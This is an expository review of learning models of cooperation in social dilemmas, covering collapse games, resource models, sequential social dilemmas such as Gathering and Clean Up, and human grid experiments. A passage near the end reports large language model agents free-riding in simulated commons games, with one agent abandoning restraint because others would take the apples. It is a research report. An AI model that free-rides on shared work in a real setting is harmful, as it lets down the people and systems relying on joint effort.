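*Collective cooperative intelligence* uses an example to show how patience can resolve such a dilemma. In the prosperous state, two players play a public goods game with r = 1.2 and a contribution of 5. Each player earns 1 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player loses 2 and the other gains 3. Each defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the environment collapses in that round. After a collapse, each player loses 5 a round whatever they do, and the environment has a 1% chance of recovering in each round.

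Barfuss and colleagues followed the averaged learning equations from 250 random starting points at each discount factor γ. The players ended up defecting when γ was below about 0.7 and cooperating when it was above about 0.85. Between those values, the outcome depended on where they started.

The payoffs explain this pattern. If the partner always cooperates, a player who defects gets 3 with a probability of 90% and −5 with a probability of 10%. That averages 2.2, or 1.2 more than cooperating earns. But the defector also runs a 10% risk of starting the next round in the degraded state. If Δ is the difference in long-run value between the two states, cooperating is better when

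0.1γΔ > 1.2

Under full cooperation, the payoff per round is 6 higher in the prosperous state, and this difference has a 99% chance of lasting into the next round. The total discounted difference is therefore Δ = 6/(1 − 0.99γ), and cooperating gives a higher return than defecting when γ is above 0.67.

If the partner always defects, prosperity is less worth protecting because it will probably end soon anyway. At γ = 0.8, for example, Δ is 28.8 with a cooperating partner and 10.9 with a defecting one. Cooperating with a defector is the better choice only when γ is above 0.91. When γ is between 0.67 and 0.91, each player does best by matching the other, as in a stag hunt.

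By this calculation, mutual defection is still stable at discount factors somewhat above 0.85, although Barfuss and colleagues describe cooperation as the outcome from any starting point at those values. The discrepancy is small because few random starting points lead to defection. At γ = 0.85, two identical learners end up defecting only if they initially cooperate less than about 21% of the time.

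Learning becomes very slow near the boundary between the two outcomes. In one example at γ = 0.75, one player started at 95% cooperation. Both players ended up defecting if the other started at 16.47584%, and cooperating if it started at 16.47587%. In both runs, the policies seemed to settle after about 180 steps and barely changed for more than 200 more, before the two runs moved to opposite extremes. The two million rounds of spurious cooperation described earlier had a different cause. Here the learners' values are accurate, and learning is slow because the incentives to cooperate and defect almost balance.

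Across the random starts, learning at discount factors near 0.75 took about twice as long as at low ones and roughly ten times as long as at high ones. Ecologists look for this kind of slowing as an early warning that an ecosystem is near a tipping point, and Barfuss and colleagues suggest using it the same way for groups of learners. But the slowing does not indicate which way the group will go.

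The outcome can also depend on history. When Barfuss and colleagues gradually raised the discount factor while the agents kept learning, defectors switched to cooperation at about 0.83. When they lowered it again, cooperation lasted until about 0.7. A temporary increase in patience can therefore have a lasting effect, as a temporary rise in temperature did in the stag hunt. The agents never stopped exploring, because learners who are certain of one action barely respond to new incentives. Exploration also led defectors to switch at 0.83 instead of 0.91, because their occasional cooperation made prosperity last longer and so more worth protecting.

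### A thousand learners and one resource

Wang and colleagues take the resource model with payoffs that depend on E and replace the replicator equation with Q-learning on a network. Each round has four steps:

1. Each agent cooperates or defects, using the softmax rule at T = 0.5.
2. It receives its average payoff against its neighbours at the current resource level.
3. It updates the Q-value of the action it took, with α = 0.4 and γ = 0.
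4. The resource changes by E(1 − E)[ρx − (1 − x)]/τ, where x is now the average probability of cooperating. If this would take it below 0 or above 1, it stops at that limit.

The standard settings are 1,000 agents, ρ = 2 and τ = 10. Agents neither observe the resource nor value future rewards, so none of them cooperates in order to preserve it. This differs greatly from the collapse game, where cooperation depends entirely on concern for the future.

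To describe the whole population with one equation, Wang and colleagues use a mean-field approximation, which replaces each agent's actual neighbours with the population average. Every neighbour then cooperates independently with probability x. Since rewards are averages over neighbours, the number of neighbours drops out of the equation. A further simplification concerns how often an agent updates each Q-value. The speed at which the Q-value of action i changes is

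vᵢ = αx̄ᵢ(πᵢ − Qᵢ)

where x̄ᵢ is the population's average probability of taking that action. Hu and colleagues' flow equation uses the agent's own probability instead. In a population that cooperates half the time, the new equation lets an agent that almost always defects update its estimate of cooperation in half of all rounds. It therefore leaves out the neglected estimates that caused spurious cooperation in earlier models.

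Wang and colleagues compared the equation with simulations on four kinds of network, using the game in which scarcity favours cooperation.

| Network | How agents are linked | Match with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Random regular | At random, with the same number of neighbours each | Close |
| Erdős–Rényi | At random, with varying numbers of neighbours | Close |
| Barabási–Albert | A few hubs have many links | Close |
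| Random geometric | To agents nearby in space | Visibly worse, especially for the resource |

On all four networks, the typical error was around 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, for both cooperation and the resource. It generally shrank as the population or the number of neighbours grew. The error was larger on the geometric network, probably because nearby agents affect each other's behaviour, which the approximation ignores. The test was also fairly easy, because the payoffs of the two actions are close enough at T = 0.5 that agents keep trying both, so few estimates go out of date.

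In this game, Q-learners approach a steady state instead of cycling as the replicator population does. At rest, cooperation must equal 1/(1 + ρ), or the resource would still be changing. The resource level then has to give the agents just enough incentive to cooperate at that rate. Solving for it gives:

| Restoration by each cooperator (ρ) | Cooperation | Resource level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 40% |
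| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 63% |

Wang and colleagues' simulations show the same pattern. When each cooperator restores more, the resource improves, but that makes defecting more attractive, and cooperation falls. The cooperation rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a group manages a resource.

They also reversed the payoffs, so that abundance favours cooperation and scarcity favours defection. Success and failure then reinforce themselves. Groups that started with little cooperation and a poor resource ended up with a depleted one, even at ρ = 2, while groups with better starts reached abundance and high cooperation.

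How fast the resource changes matters because learners need time to adapt. Suppose the resource is half full, 20% of agents cooperate and ρ = 2. At τ = 10 the resource falls by 0.01 in the first round, but at τ = 0.1 it falls by 1, which wipes it out. It can't recover, because the factor E(1 − E) is zero once E is zero. In the game where scarcity favours cooperation, agents at τ = 0.1 learned to cooperate only after the resource was gone. With τ at 2 or more, the resource survived. In the reversed game, starting from low cooperation, the resource collapsed at τ = 0.1, 2 and 5 and recovered only at τ = 10.

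These results about speed come from the equation alone, with no simulated networks to check them. The missing check matters most in the reversed game, where a small error could lead the population to the opposite outcome. The instant extinction also happens partly because the resource is updated in rounds. In the continuous version of the same rule, the resource can get very close to zero but never reaches it.

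### Exploration and recovery

Wang and colleagues' learners settle because they explore, whereas the replicator population cycles. Exploration also made learners spiral into the equilibrium of matching pennies. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to games with several states and shows that exploration can also help cooperation recover.

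Their agents use actor-critic learning, in which a critic estimates the values and an actor adjusts the policy, here with a bonus for remaining random. Let z = ln(x/(1 − x)) measure an agent's preference for cooperating in a given state, and let D be the long-run value of cooperating minus that of defecting. The averaged equation is

dz/dt = D − Tz

This is the softmax learning equation from earlier, with long-run values in place of immediate payoffs. The term −Tz makes old preferences fade. If the two actions became equally valuable, a preference would halve every 0.69/T units of time. Without exploration, the preference would never fade, so an agent that had long done better by defecting would keep defecting until cooperating had built up an equally large advantage.

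Geng and colleagues prove that without exploration, no equilibrium in which all agents randomise in every state can attract all nearby policies. With exploration, such an equilibrium is stable if T exceeds the rate at which the agents' responses to each other would amplify a small deviation. They tested this in a two-state version of matching pennies. With γ = 0.95, learning was chaotic at T = 0, but at T = 0.1 it reached the equilibrium from all ten sampled starting policies.

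Their example of cooperation comes from work by Christian Hilbe and colleagues in 2018. In the prosperous state, two players play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. If either defects, the environment degrades and both earn nothing until it recovers, which has a 5% chance of happening in each round whatever they do. Geng and colleagues plot the learning paths at γ = 0.9 for four temperatures. For two identical learners, the equation gives these rates of cooperation in the prosperous state:

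| Temperature | Where learning leads |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% if they start below 47%; nearly 100% if they start above |
| 1.5 | Nearly 100% from every start |
| 3 | 52% if they start below 82%; nearly 100% if they start above |
| 5.5 | 51% from every start |

In this game, defecting gains an agent at most 1 more than cooperating, which is the cost it saves. At T = 1.5, an advantage of 1 is too small to sustain a strong preference, so even agents that had settled on defecting come to cooperate about a third of the time. Prosperity then lasts longer and defection's advantage shrinks to 0.56, which raises cooperation further. Once cooperation passes about 48%, cooperating becomes the more valuable action and soon takes over. At T = 0.5, cooperation among defectors rises only to 13%, which is too low to start this process.

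The cooperation at T = 1.5 is real by the test used earlier, because defecting would lower a player's long-run value by about 24. At T = 5.5, the players choose almost at random.

Exploration works here because the environment already gives patient agents a reason to cooperate. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, it never raised cooperation above 50%. In this game, every starting point leads to cooperation only when T is between about 0.9 and 1.9, and doubling all the payoffs would double both limits. The derivation assumes that the critic learns much faster than the actor, so that agents always value their current options correctly. In the matching pennies simulations, the critic's learning rate was 100,000 times the actor's. Ordinary Q-learners can have badly outdated estimates, so they may not recover the same way.

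### Fisheries and climate

The collapse game began as a model of climate cooperation. In *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020) asked how severe a collapse must be for cooperation to be worthwhile. They found that, for large groups, the critical impact divided by the number of actors approaches a fixed value that does not depend on the multiplier r.

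The two-player example illustrates this if we add players and divide the same total risk of collapse among them. At γ = 0.9, full cooperation between two players is stable only if each would lose about 0.9 a round in a collapse. With ten players the loss has to be about 22 each, and with a hundred about 265, although each player's contribution is still only 5. Each of a hundred players controls only a hundredth of the risk, so restraint is worthwhile for a player only if the loss is very large. Cooperation therefore depends heavily on how likely and how harmful each actor believes a collapse to be. The 2020 paper uses this to help explain why polarised beliefs about climate change can threaten global agreements.

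For fisheries, the models suggest acting before a stock declines. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (2026) compares penalties for defectors at different resource levels in an evolutionary model. Penalties while the resource was abundant could turn an inevitable tragedy of the commons into a game with two stable outcomes, one of them full cooperation. Penalties during scarcity tended to produce cycles or a steady mixture of cooperation and defection. This agrees with the resource model above, in which the incentive to cooperate appears when the resource is scarce and disappears when it recovers.

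Waiting also makes recovery harder. The economists Wagener and de Zeeuw conclude from their tipping games that an ecosystem that could physically recover might never do so, because its users cannot agree on the necessary restraint. But Barfuss, Donges and Bethge (2024), in *Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements*, find that a tipping point can either make conservation self-sustaining or undermine it, even if the users never respond to each other directly.

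These results are not forecasts for a particular fishery or treaty. A threshold such as γ = 0.7 applies only to one set of invented payoffs, and nobody can look up a government's discount factor. Fish in real stocks differ in age and location, and stocks have random good and bad years, while these models describe the environment with two states or a single number. The users in the models are also identical and cannot negotiate or pass laws.

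The hardest assumption to defend for climate is that agents learn from experience how valuable it is to avoid a collapse. In the two-player example, a collapse lasts 100 rounds on average, and a trial-and-error learner would have to live through many of them to estimate the damage accurately. Fishing crews get a new season every year, but they may still learn too late. According to *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026), simulated harvesters typically deplete their resource before they learn restraint, and a real fish stock might not survive that long.

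The equations can also describe agents that already have an accurate model of their environment and so don't need to learn from repeated disasters. This interpretation is more plausible for climate, since governments rely on scientific projections. But it assumes that everyone knows where the tipping point is and agrees on the damage. Barfuss and colleagues (2025) list the effects of uncertainty and delayed consequences on learning among the open questions.

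## What if cooperation is a skill that agents must first learn?

In the collapse game and the resource models, an agent that prefers to cooperate can do so immediately, but most real cooperation takes practice. A fishing crew that wants to spare a declining stock has to find out where fish are scarce, avoid those places and still catch enough elsewhere. None of these steps is cooperation by itself. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the sequential social dilemma to model such cases.

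A sequential social dilemma is a stochastic game in which agents take small actions, such as stepping forward or turning left, and cooperation and defection are properties of whole policies. The total rewards of cooperative and defecting policies must follow the usual pattern for a social dilemma, in which greed, fear or both give agents a motive to defect.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues built two such games on a grid. In Gathering, two players collect apples, each worth 1, which grow back after a fixed delay. A player can also fire a beam, which removes a rival from the game for a while if it hits them twice. The shooter earns no reward for this but can collect apples alone until the rival returns. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance earns a reward, which is larger if both are there. Defection means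 firing often in Gathering and hunting alone in Wolfpack.

Each agent sees a window of 16 by 21 coloured squares, which can show far too many different patterns to list in a table of Q-values. The agents therefore use deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate a Q-value for each of eight actions. Both agents learn at once, and each treats the other as part of its environment, so training is not guaranteed to converge.

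After 40 million steps of training, agents in Gathering fired more often if apples were scarce or if a hit removed the rival for longer. They mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, a larger team reward or a larger capture distance led to more joint captures. The wolves learned to cooperate in two ways. Some pairs met first and then hunted together, while in others the wolf that found the prey waited for its partner.

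Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents instead of the games.

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor γ | More firing | More hunting alone |
| More stored experience to learn from | Less firing | Less hunting alone |
| Larger neural network | More firing | Less hunting alone |

Patience made agents less cooperative in Gathering, although it usually helped cooperation in the simpler games. To remove a rival, an agent spends time aiming now so that it can collect more apples later. An apple 50 steps away keeps 61% of its value at γ = 0.99 but only 0.5% at γ = 0.9, so an impatient agent has little reason to fire.

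A larger network helps agents learn whichever behaviour is harder. That is defection in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and cooperation in Wolfpack, where hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so a model with ready-made actions could not have predicted the difference. Leibo and colleagues compared only two network sizes and did not measure the difficulty of each behaviour separately, so their explanation is plausible but not firmly established.

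Later work moved to larger groups, often in Clean Up and Harvest, the two apple games in which Wang, Hughes and colleagues evolved inner rewards. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a suite of about 85 test scenarios. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt nine such games to run on graphics processors.

### Reducing the game to a payoff matrix

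These games are too complicated to solve directly, but a modeller can reduce one to an ordinary game between a few trained policies. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey this approach, which has five steps:

1. Train agents under various conditions, so that they learn different policies.
2. Sort the policies into types, such as cooperative and defecting.
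3. Stop the learning, draw a policy for each player and let them play an episode.
4. Repeat this for every combination of types, and enter the average total rewards in a payoff matrix.
5. Treat each type as a strategy, and apply the replicator equation or another evolutionary model.

Leibo and colleagues stopped at step 4. Most of the social dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. In Wolfpack they found prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and hawk-dove games, depending on the team reward and the capture distance.

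For step 5, the replicator equation becomes hard to use with many policies, because its paths are practical to draw for only three or four strategies. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, proposed a ranking based on finite populations instead. Each player in the game has its own population of N agents, who all use the same policy. Occasionally a mutant with a different policy appears in one population and either takes over or dies out. If Δ is how much more the mutant earns than the agents it would replace, its chance of taking over is

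(1 − exp(−Δ/T)) / (1 − exp(−NΔ/T))

This is the earlier formula for a fixation probability, with the same payoff difference at every step, so a mutant that earns the same as the others again has a 1/N chance of fixation. The method calculates the share of time the populations spend at each combination of policies in the long run and ranks the combinations by that share. Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, applied it to deep Q-networks they had trained to play a graph-colouring game in different styles.

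### An example with invented payoffs

Suppose two agents share an orchard, and training has produced three policies. A restrained agent leaves enough apples for the trees to recover, and a greedy agent picks everything it can reach. A reciprocal agent is restrained until its partner picks too much, and then becomes greedy. The table gives the average number of apples an agent collects per episode. All the numbers are invented.

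| Own policy | Restrained partner | Greedy partner | Reciprocal partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Greedy | 40 | 15 | 18 |
| Reciprocal | 30 | 14 | 30 |

With only the restrained and greedy policies, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so the greedy policy spreads. With only the greedy and reciprocal policies, it is a stag hunt, and reciprocal agents take over if they start as more than 1/13 (about 8%) of the population. The next table compares the replicator equation, starting from equal shares, with α-Rank at T = 10 and N = 50.

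| Policies in the matrix | Replicator equation | α-Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained, greedy | Everyone greedy | Both players greedy, nearly 100% of the time |
| Greedy, reciprocal | Everyone reciprocal | Both players reciprocal, nearly 100% of the time |
| All three | Restrained and reciprocal agents only | Both players greedy, 96% of the time |

The two methods disagree about the full matrix because only α-Rank includes chance. When both populations are reciprocal, a restrained mutant earns the same 30 apples as the reciprocal agents and has a 1 in 50 chance of taking over its population. If it does, the other population gains 10 apples per agent by becoming greedy. Mutual greed is much harder to leave, because a reciprocal mutant earns 1 apple less than the greedy agents around it and takes over only 0.07% of the time. Wellman and colleagues describe repeating the ranking at different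 selection strengths until it stops changing. Stronger selection (a lower T) would favour greed even more in this example.

### What the matrix leaves out

The example also shows how strongly the conclusion depends on which policies the modeller includes. Someone who trained only restrained and greedy agents would conclude that cooperation was hopeless, even though a reciprocal policy was possible. Training does not necessarily produce a reciprocal policy by itself. According to *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), Lerer and Peysakhovich built reciprocal agents in 2018 by teaching them a cooperative and a defecting policy and making them switch between the two according to the partner's behaviour.

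A modeller can also search for missing policies automatically. Policy-space response oracles, which Wellman and colleagues describe, solves the current matrix, trains a new policy against frozen agents that play the solution, adds this policy to the matrix and repeats. The solution can get worse before it gets better. In one game from the survey, a player restricted to the worst of four strategies could gain 3 by switching to the best strategy outside the matrix. The possible gain rises to 4 when the matrix contains two strategies and to 5 when it contains three, and falls to zero only when it contains all four.

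The payoffs are estimates. Suppose the number of apples in the orchard example varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 10. Guo and colleagues estimated payoffs in their games from 30 episodes. An average over that many episodes would have a standard error of 1.8 here, so an error of 2 would not be unusual. But if the reciprocal policy appeared to earn 16 against a greedy partner instead of 14, α-Rank would predict mutual greed 13% of the time instead of 96%. A thousand episodes would reduce the standard error to 0.3.

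If policies are sorted badly into cooperators and defectors, running more episodes will not correct the error. Leibo and colleagues define the two types by a measure of behaviour. For example, agents that fire below a certain rate count as cooperators, those that fire above a higher rate count as defectors, and those in between belong to neither type. In their experiments, however, they sorted policies by training conditions, taking cooperators from worlds with plenty of apples or short removals and defectors from worlds with scarce apples and long removals. They then matched these agents in worlds with other settings. A "cooperator" from a rich world might do badly in a poor one partly because it has never practised finding scarce apples, which would make cooperation look less rewarding than it is.

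Guo and colleagues instead classified agents by the reward they had trained on. Cooperators had trained on the group's total reward, and defectors on their individual reward. This rule has a different weakness, because agents that share a reward may learn to let others do the work. In Clean Up, groups that trained on a fully shared reward earned little more than half as much as groups that shared part of it, so the "cooperators" were not the best available.

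Even a good rule for classifying behaviour as cooperation does not show how agents cooperate. Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Matrix*, point out that players in Clean Up could take turns cleaning the river or each look after their own stretch. Taking turns depends on trust, and dividing the river depends on respecting boundaries, but a matrix would probably label both "cooperate". The matrix also leaves out how hard it is to learn to cooperate. In the replicator equation, a lone hunter can become a skilled partner simply by copying one, so the equation cannot reproduce the effect of network size in Wolfpack.

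The matrix is therefore most useful for the limited question of whether an agent would gain by switching from one of these policies to another. It is weak evidence that no better policy exists, or that agents would learn the better of the policies it compares.

### Giving the agents social motives

Selfish learners can manage a shared resource when the group is small. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained agents in a version of Harvest and added players one at a time. With two to four players, the agents kept the apples growing in all five training runs, but with five to seven they soon ate everything. As in the two-state public goods game, restraint becomes less worthwhile for each agent as the group grows, because more agents share the loss from slower regrowth.

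Guo and colleagues tested whether sharing rewards could prevent such failures. Their agents learned with proximal policy optimisation, a common policy gradient method, and gave part of every reward to the other players. The table shows average returns at different levels of sharing, measured by how much an agent gained from another player's reward relative to an equal reward of its own.

| Weight on another player's reward | Clean Up | Harvest (open map) | Coop Mining |
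|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0 | 67 | 446 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 70 | 727 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 283 | 741 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 393 | 729 |
| 1 (fully shared) | 970 | 420 | 726 |

In Coop Mining, players can mine iron alone or more valuable gold together, and a small social motive is enough for them to cooperate. In Harvest, they must share rewards almost completely. Returns in Clean Up are highest when the social motive has an intermediate weight, probably because a fully shared reward makes it hard for an agent to tell whether its own cleaning helped. The motive that works best therefore depends on the game, as it did when inner rewards evolved. But the researchers imposed these motives, so the results do not show that selfish agents would adopt them.

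Willis and colleagues designed a stricter test of such a remedy. They start with agents that have already learned to be selfish, then gradually increase the sharing to look for the smallest amount that gives the group its best result. Cooperation that emerges from this unfavourable start is less likely to be an accident of the initial policies.

Altruism can also make a measure of cooperation misleading. Guo and colleagues measured cooperation in Harvest by the number of apples left on the map. Some altruistic agents left apples for others, which raised the cooperation score but lowered the group's return. In extreme cases, agents may score well without picking any apples.

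### Cost and noise

Training time used to be the main obstacle to this research. A billion steps of Coins, one of the simplest games, took about 150 or 1,300 hours in Melting Pot, depending on the software library. SocialJax does it in under 3 hours on one graphics processor. Clean Up runs about 50 to 140 times faster than before. Researchers now have time to repeat an experiment with different settings and random starts, which they need to do because the results vary so much. In one of Willis and colleagues' seven-player games, groups whose members kept 46% of their own rewards earned 208 on average, with a standard deviation of 231 between runs, so a single run could have suggested either success or failure. When members kept 29%, the average was 540 and the standard deviation only 45.

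A failure to cooperate in a simulated world can be hard to interpret because it may come from the incentives, a network that is too small, or too little exploration. Willis and colleagues reduce this problem by training each agent alone on the basic skills before adding other players.

Leibo and colleagues accept that a more realistic model is worth having only if it leads to different conclusions, as their results on network size do. Hertz and colleagues suggest choosing between the two kinds of model using a distinction from the statistician L. J. Savage. Matrix games suit "small worlds", where people can foresee the consequences of their choices and plan ahead, while simulated environments suit "large worlds", where people cannot and have to explore. On this view, a simple game is enough to study whether a known penalty would deter overfishing, but a simulated world is more useful for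 studying whether crews could work out a system of territories by themselves.

### Meeting unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can adapt too closely to each other. Melting Pot therefore tests them in new social situations with background populations of other trained agents.

SocialJax offers a simpler test, because Guo and colleagues mixed cooperators and defectors that had trained in separate groups. In Harvest on an open map, a single defector did severe damage. It took the last apple in a patch, after which nothing grew there, and the cooperators held back even more when it was present. On a map with two separate rooms, similar damage took more than one defector, because a lone defector had to find its way into the second room after emptying the first. In Clean Up, apples grew only if at least three agents cleaned, and when they did, a defector earned more than the cleaners.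 The Harvest cooperators, having trained only with each other, had evidently not learned to protect the apples from defectors.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes the surroundings unfamiliar as well, and tests eight large language models instead of agents that learn from scratch. In its version of Clean Up, agents must discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. In its version of Harvest, hidden rules link an apple's colour and ripeness to its value and regrowth. Five agents play five trials under the same rules and keep notes between trials. They cannot communicate, and each sees only its own reward.

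When all five agents used the same model, most teams improved after the first trial, but fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on. In teams of Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemma 4, total cleaning and returns stayed high, which is consistent with a sensible division of labour. In teams of four other models, including GPT-6-Sol, both fell, which suggests free-riding. No team kept the orchard alive for a full trial in Harvest, although the Claude teams made it last much longer than the others.

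The researchers then put five different models in one group. In Clean Up, the Claude agent went on cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The group collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but the Claude agent earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In Harvest, the Claude agent stopped leaving apples to regrow and explained in its notes that the others would take them anyway. The orchard disappeared as quickly as it had with teams of the other models.

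The contrast fits the structure of the games. One agent can clean a river for everyone, but when one agent leaves apples on the tree, the other four can take them. However, Guo and colleagues tested each game with only three sets of rules, so small differences between models may be due to chance. An agent's notes are also only its own account of its reasons. The agents had learned from text before playing, so the results provide little evidence about learners that start with random policies. Guo and colleagues describe training such learners to adapt to hidden rules as an open challenge.

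## Do the models describe how people behave?

Researchers have tested the imitation rules by paying people to play social dilemmas on a virtual grid, where each player can see what the neighbours did and earned. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues divided 400 students into groups of 16, each on a four-by-four grid. Opposite edges of the grid were joined, so every student had four neighbours, and in each of 25 rounds a student chose one action towards all four. The game was equivalent to a donation game with b = €0.30 and c = €0.10.

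### Do people copy success?

At the start, 62% of the students' decisions matched the rule "imitate the best", under which a player adopts the action of whoever earned most, themselves included. Zheng and colleagues overstate the role of imitation when they cite this figure as the share of choices it explains. The figure includes decisions to keep the same action, and with only two actions, a player who chooses at random matches the rule half the time. Traulsen and colleagues allowed for these chance matches in their model. If 38% of choices go against the rule, roughly another 38% match it by chance, which leaves 24% as real imitation.

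The share of mismatches fell by about 4% per round, which suggests much more imitation by the end. But by then most students were defecting among other defectors, which counts as imitation even if they weren't copying anyone. Students also often switched when they had nobody to copy. Cooperators whose four neighbours had all cooperated switched 28% of the time, and defectors whose four neighbours had all defected switched 25% of the time.

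Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, checked how many matches would occur by coincidence. They combined this experiment's fixed-neighbour data with data from two experiments on larger grids, in Madrid (169 people) and Zaragoza (625 people). Between 63% and 76% of actions matched the best-earning neighbour's. They then moved the players to random places on the grid, keeping each person's sequence of actions, so that the new neighbours could not have influenced anyone. The number of matches stayed about the same.

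There was still some evidence for the Fermi rule, because the 400 students were more likely to switch when the payoff gap was larger. But the payoff gap also depends on how many neighbours cooperate. A cooperator with few cooperating neighbours earns less than nearby defectors, and may stop cooperating because the neighbours are disappointing, without comparing earnings. When Grujić and colleagues compared students with the same number of cooperating neighbours, the payoff gap no longer made a difference. Simulated players who responded only to their neighbours' actions produced a curve like the Fermi rule's, but simulating the Fermi rule did not reproduce people's responses to actions.

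Those responses follow a pattern called moody conditional cooperation. People who cooperated in the last round are more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours cooperated. People who defected are less likely to cooperate, and their neighbours' behaviour makes little difference.

A later experiment, reported in *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020), found that payoffs do have some influence. In it, 144 people played 50 rounds on the same kind of grid. Everyone saw their neighbours' actions, but only some groups saw their neighbours' earnings. According to the fitted model, each extra 10 points in the payoff gap multiplied the odds of switching by 1.9 when people could see the earnings and by 1.3 when they could not. The 1.3 figure measures how much apparent imitation arises without any comparison of earnings. The difference between the two figures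 is better evidence of imitation, although Grujić and Lenaerts note that seeing a large gap might provoke a stronger emotional reaction. In both treatments, cooperation fell from about 50% to between 30% and 40%. People therefore seem to use information about others' success when they have it, but much less consistently than the imitation models assume.

### Do networks help people cooperate?

Clusters of cooperators can survive on a grid if players reliably copy their most successful neighbour. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, the original report on the Madrid experiment, simulated this rule with the experiment's grid and payoffs. In the simulations, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100%, depending on the starting state, and never at the level people reached. In the three experiments that Grujić and colleagues compared, people's cooperation started between 55% and 70% and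 fell to between 15% and 35%.

Traulsen and colleagues also ran a control in which students got new neighbours every round. Cooperation started at 70% with fixed neighbours and 71% with changing ones, and declined similarly in both. No stable clusters formed. When the researchers added the students' rate of random choice to an imitation model, the simulated groups also cooperated about equally with fixed and changing neighbours. A comment on the experiment, *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), accepts that random choices prevented fixed neighbours from sustaining cooperation, but only "over experimentally accessible time spans", so clusters might still matter over a longer period.

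The Zaragoza researchers tested whether the shape of the network affects cooperation. *Heterogeneous Networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports their experiment with 1,229 people, about half on a grid and half on a network where some people had 2 neighbours and others up to 16. Cooperation fell from about 60% to 35% on both networks. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, 2012) suggests that the way people play explains this result. Simulated populations with the observed mix of defectors, cooperators and moody conditional cooperators reached the same level of cooperation on very different networks and with no network at all.

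Some evidence supports the models. David Rand and colleagues reported in 2014 that fixed networks sustain human cooperation if b/c is greater than the number of neighbours, which is Nowak's condition for network reciprocity, and an experiment published in 2018 supported this. However, meeting the condition is evidently not always enough. Grujić and Lenaerts chose b/c = 5 and four neighbours to meet it, but they observed less than the 45–60% cooperation they expected from Rand's results, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators.

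Grujić and colleagues cite experiments in which people cooperated more when they could change partners quickly. Partner choice also helped simulated learners cooperate, so the models and the experiments agree on this point.

### Do people learn from their payoffs?

In most public goods experiments, people start by contributing a substantial share of their money and contribute less over time. One explanation is that they want to cooperate but get discouraged when others free-ride. Another is that they start out confused and gradually learn that contributing costs them money. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation across 237 public-goods games*, compared these explanations using published experiments. They found that contributions fell faster when a player's own contribution had more influence on what that player earned. This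 is what we would expect if people learn from their payoffs, because the loss from contributing is then easier to notice.

For example, if each contributed unit returns 0.4 to every member, the giver loses 0.6. If it returns 0.8, the giver loses only 0.2, and changes in other people's contributions easily hide the loss. The large number of games makes this good evidence about the general trend. But the games came from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways, and a trend across games does not show which rule any individual followed.

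Payoff learning could also explain moody conditional cooperation. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, simulated agents that see only their own payoffs and have no information about what their neighbours do. Each agent has a probability p of cooperating and an aspiration level A, the payoff above which it is satisfied. After each round it calculates

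s = tanh(β(payoff − A))

The function tanh keeps s between −1 and 1, and β sets how strongly the agent reacts. After the agent cooperates, p rises by (1 − p)s if s is positive and falls by p|s| if s is negative. After defection, the agent updates its probability of defecting in the same way. This rule, the Bush–Mosteller model, resembles Cross learning except that an unsatisfactory payoff makes an action less likely.

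Ezaki and colleagues used the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, averaged over four neighbours. The table shows what happens after one round to an agent with p = 50%, β = 0.4 and A = 0.5.

| Cooperating neighbours | New p if the agent cooperated | New p if the agent defected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 12% |
| 4 | 88% | 3% |

A cooperator whose neighbours cooperate earns more and so becomes more likely to cooperate again, which looks like reciprocity. A defector always earns at least 1, which is satisfactory, so it becomes more likely to defect again whatever its neighbours do. In the simulations, agents took the unintended action in 20% of moves. The moody pattern appeared within 25 rounds when A was between 0 and 1, regardless of the network. Above that range, the agents no longer behaved like people.

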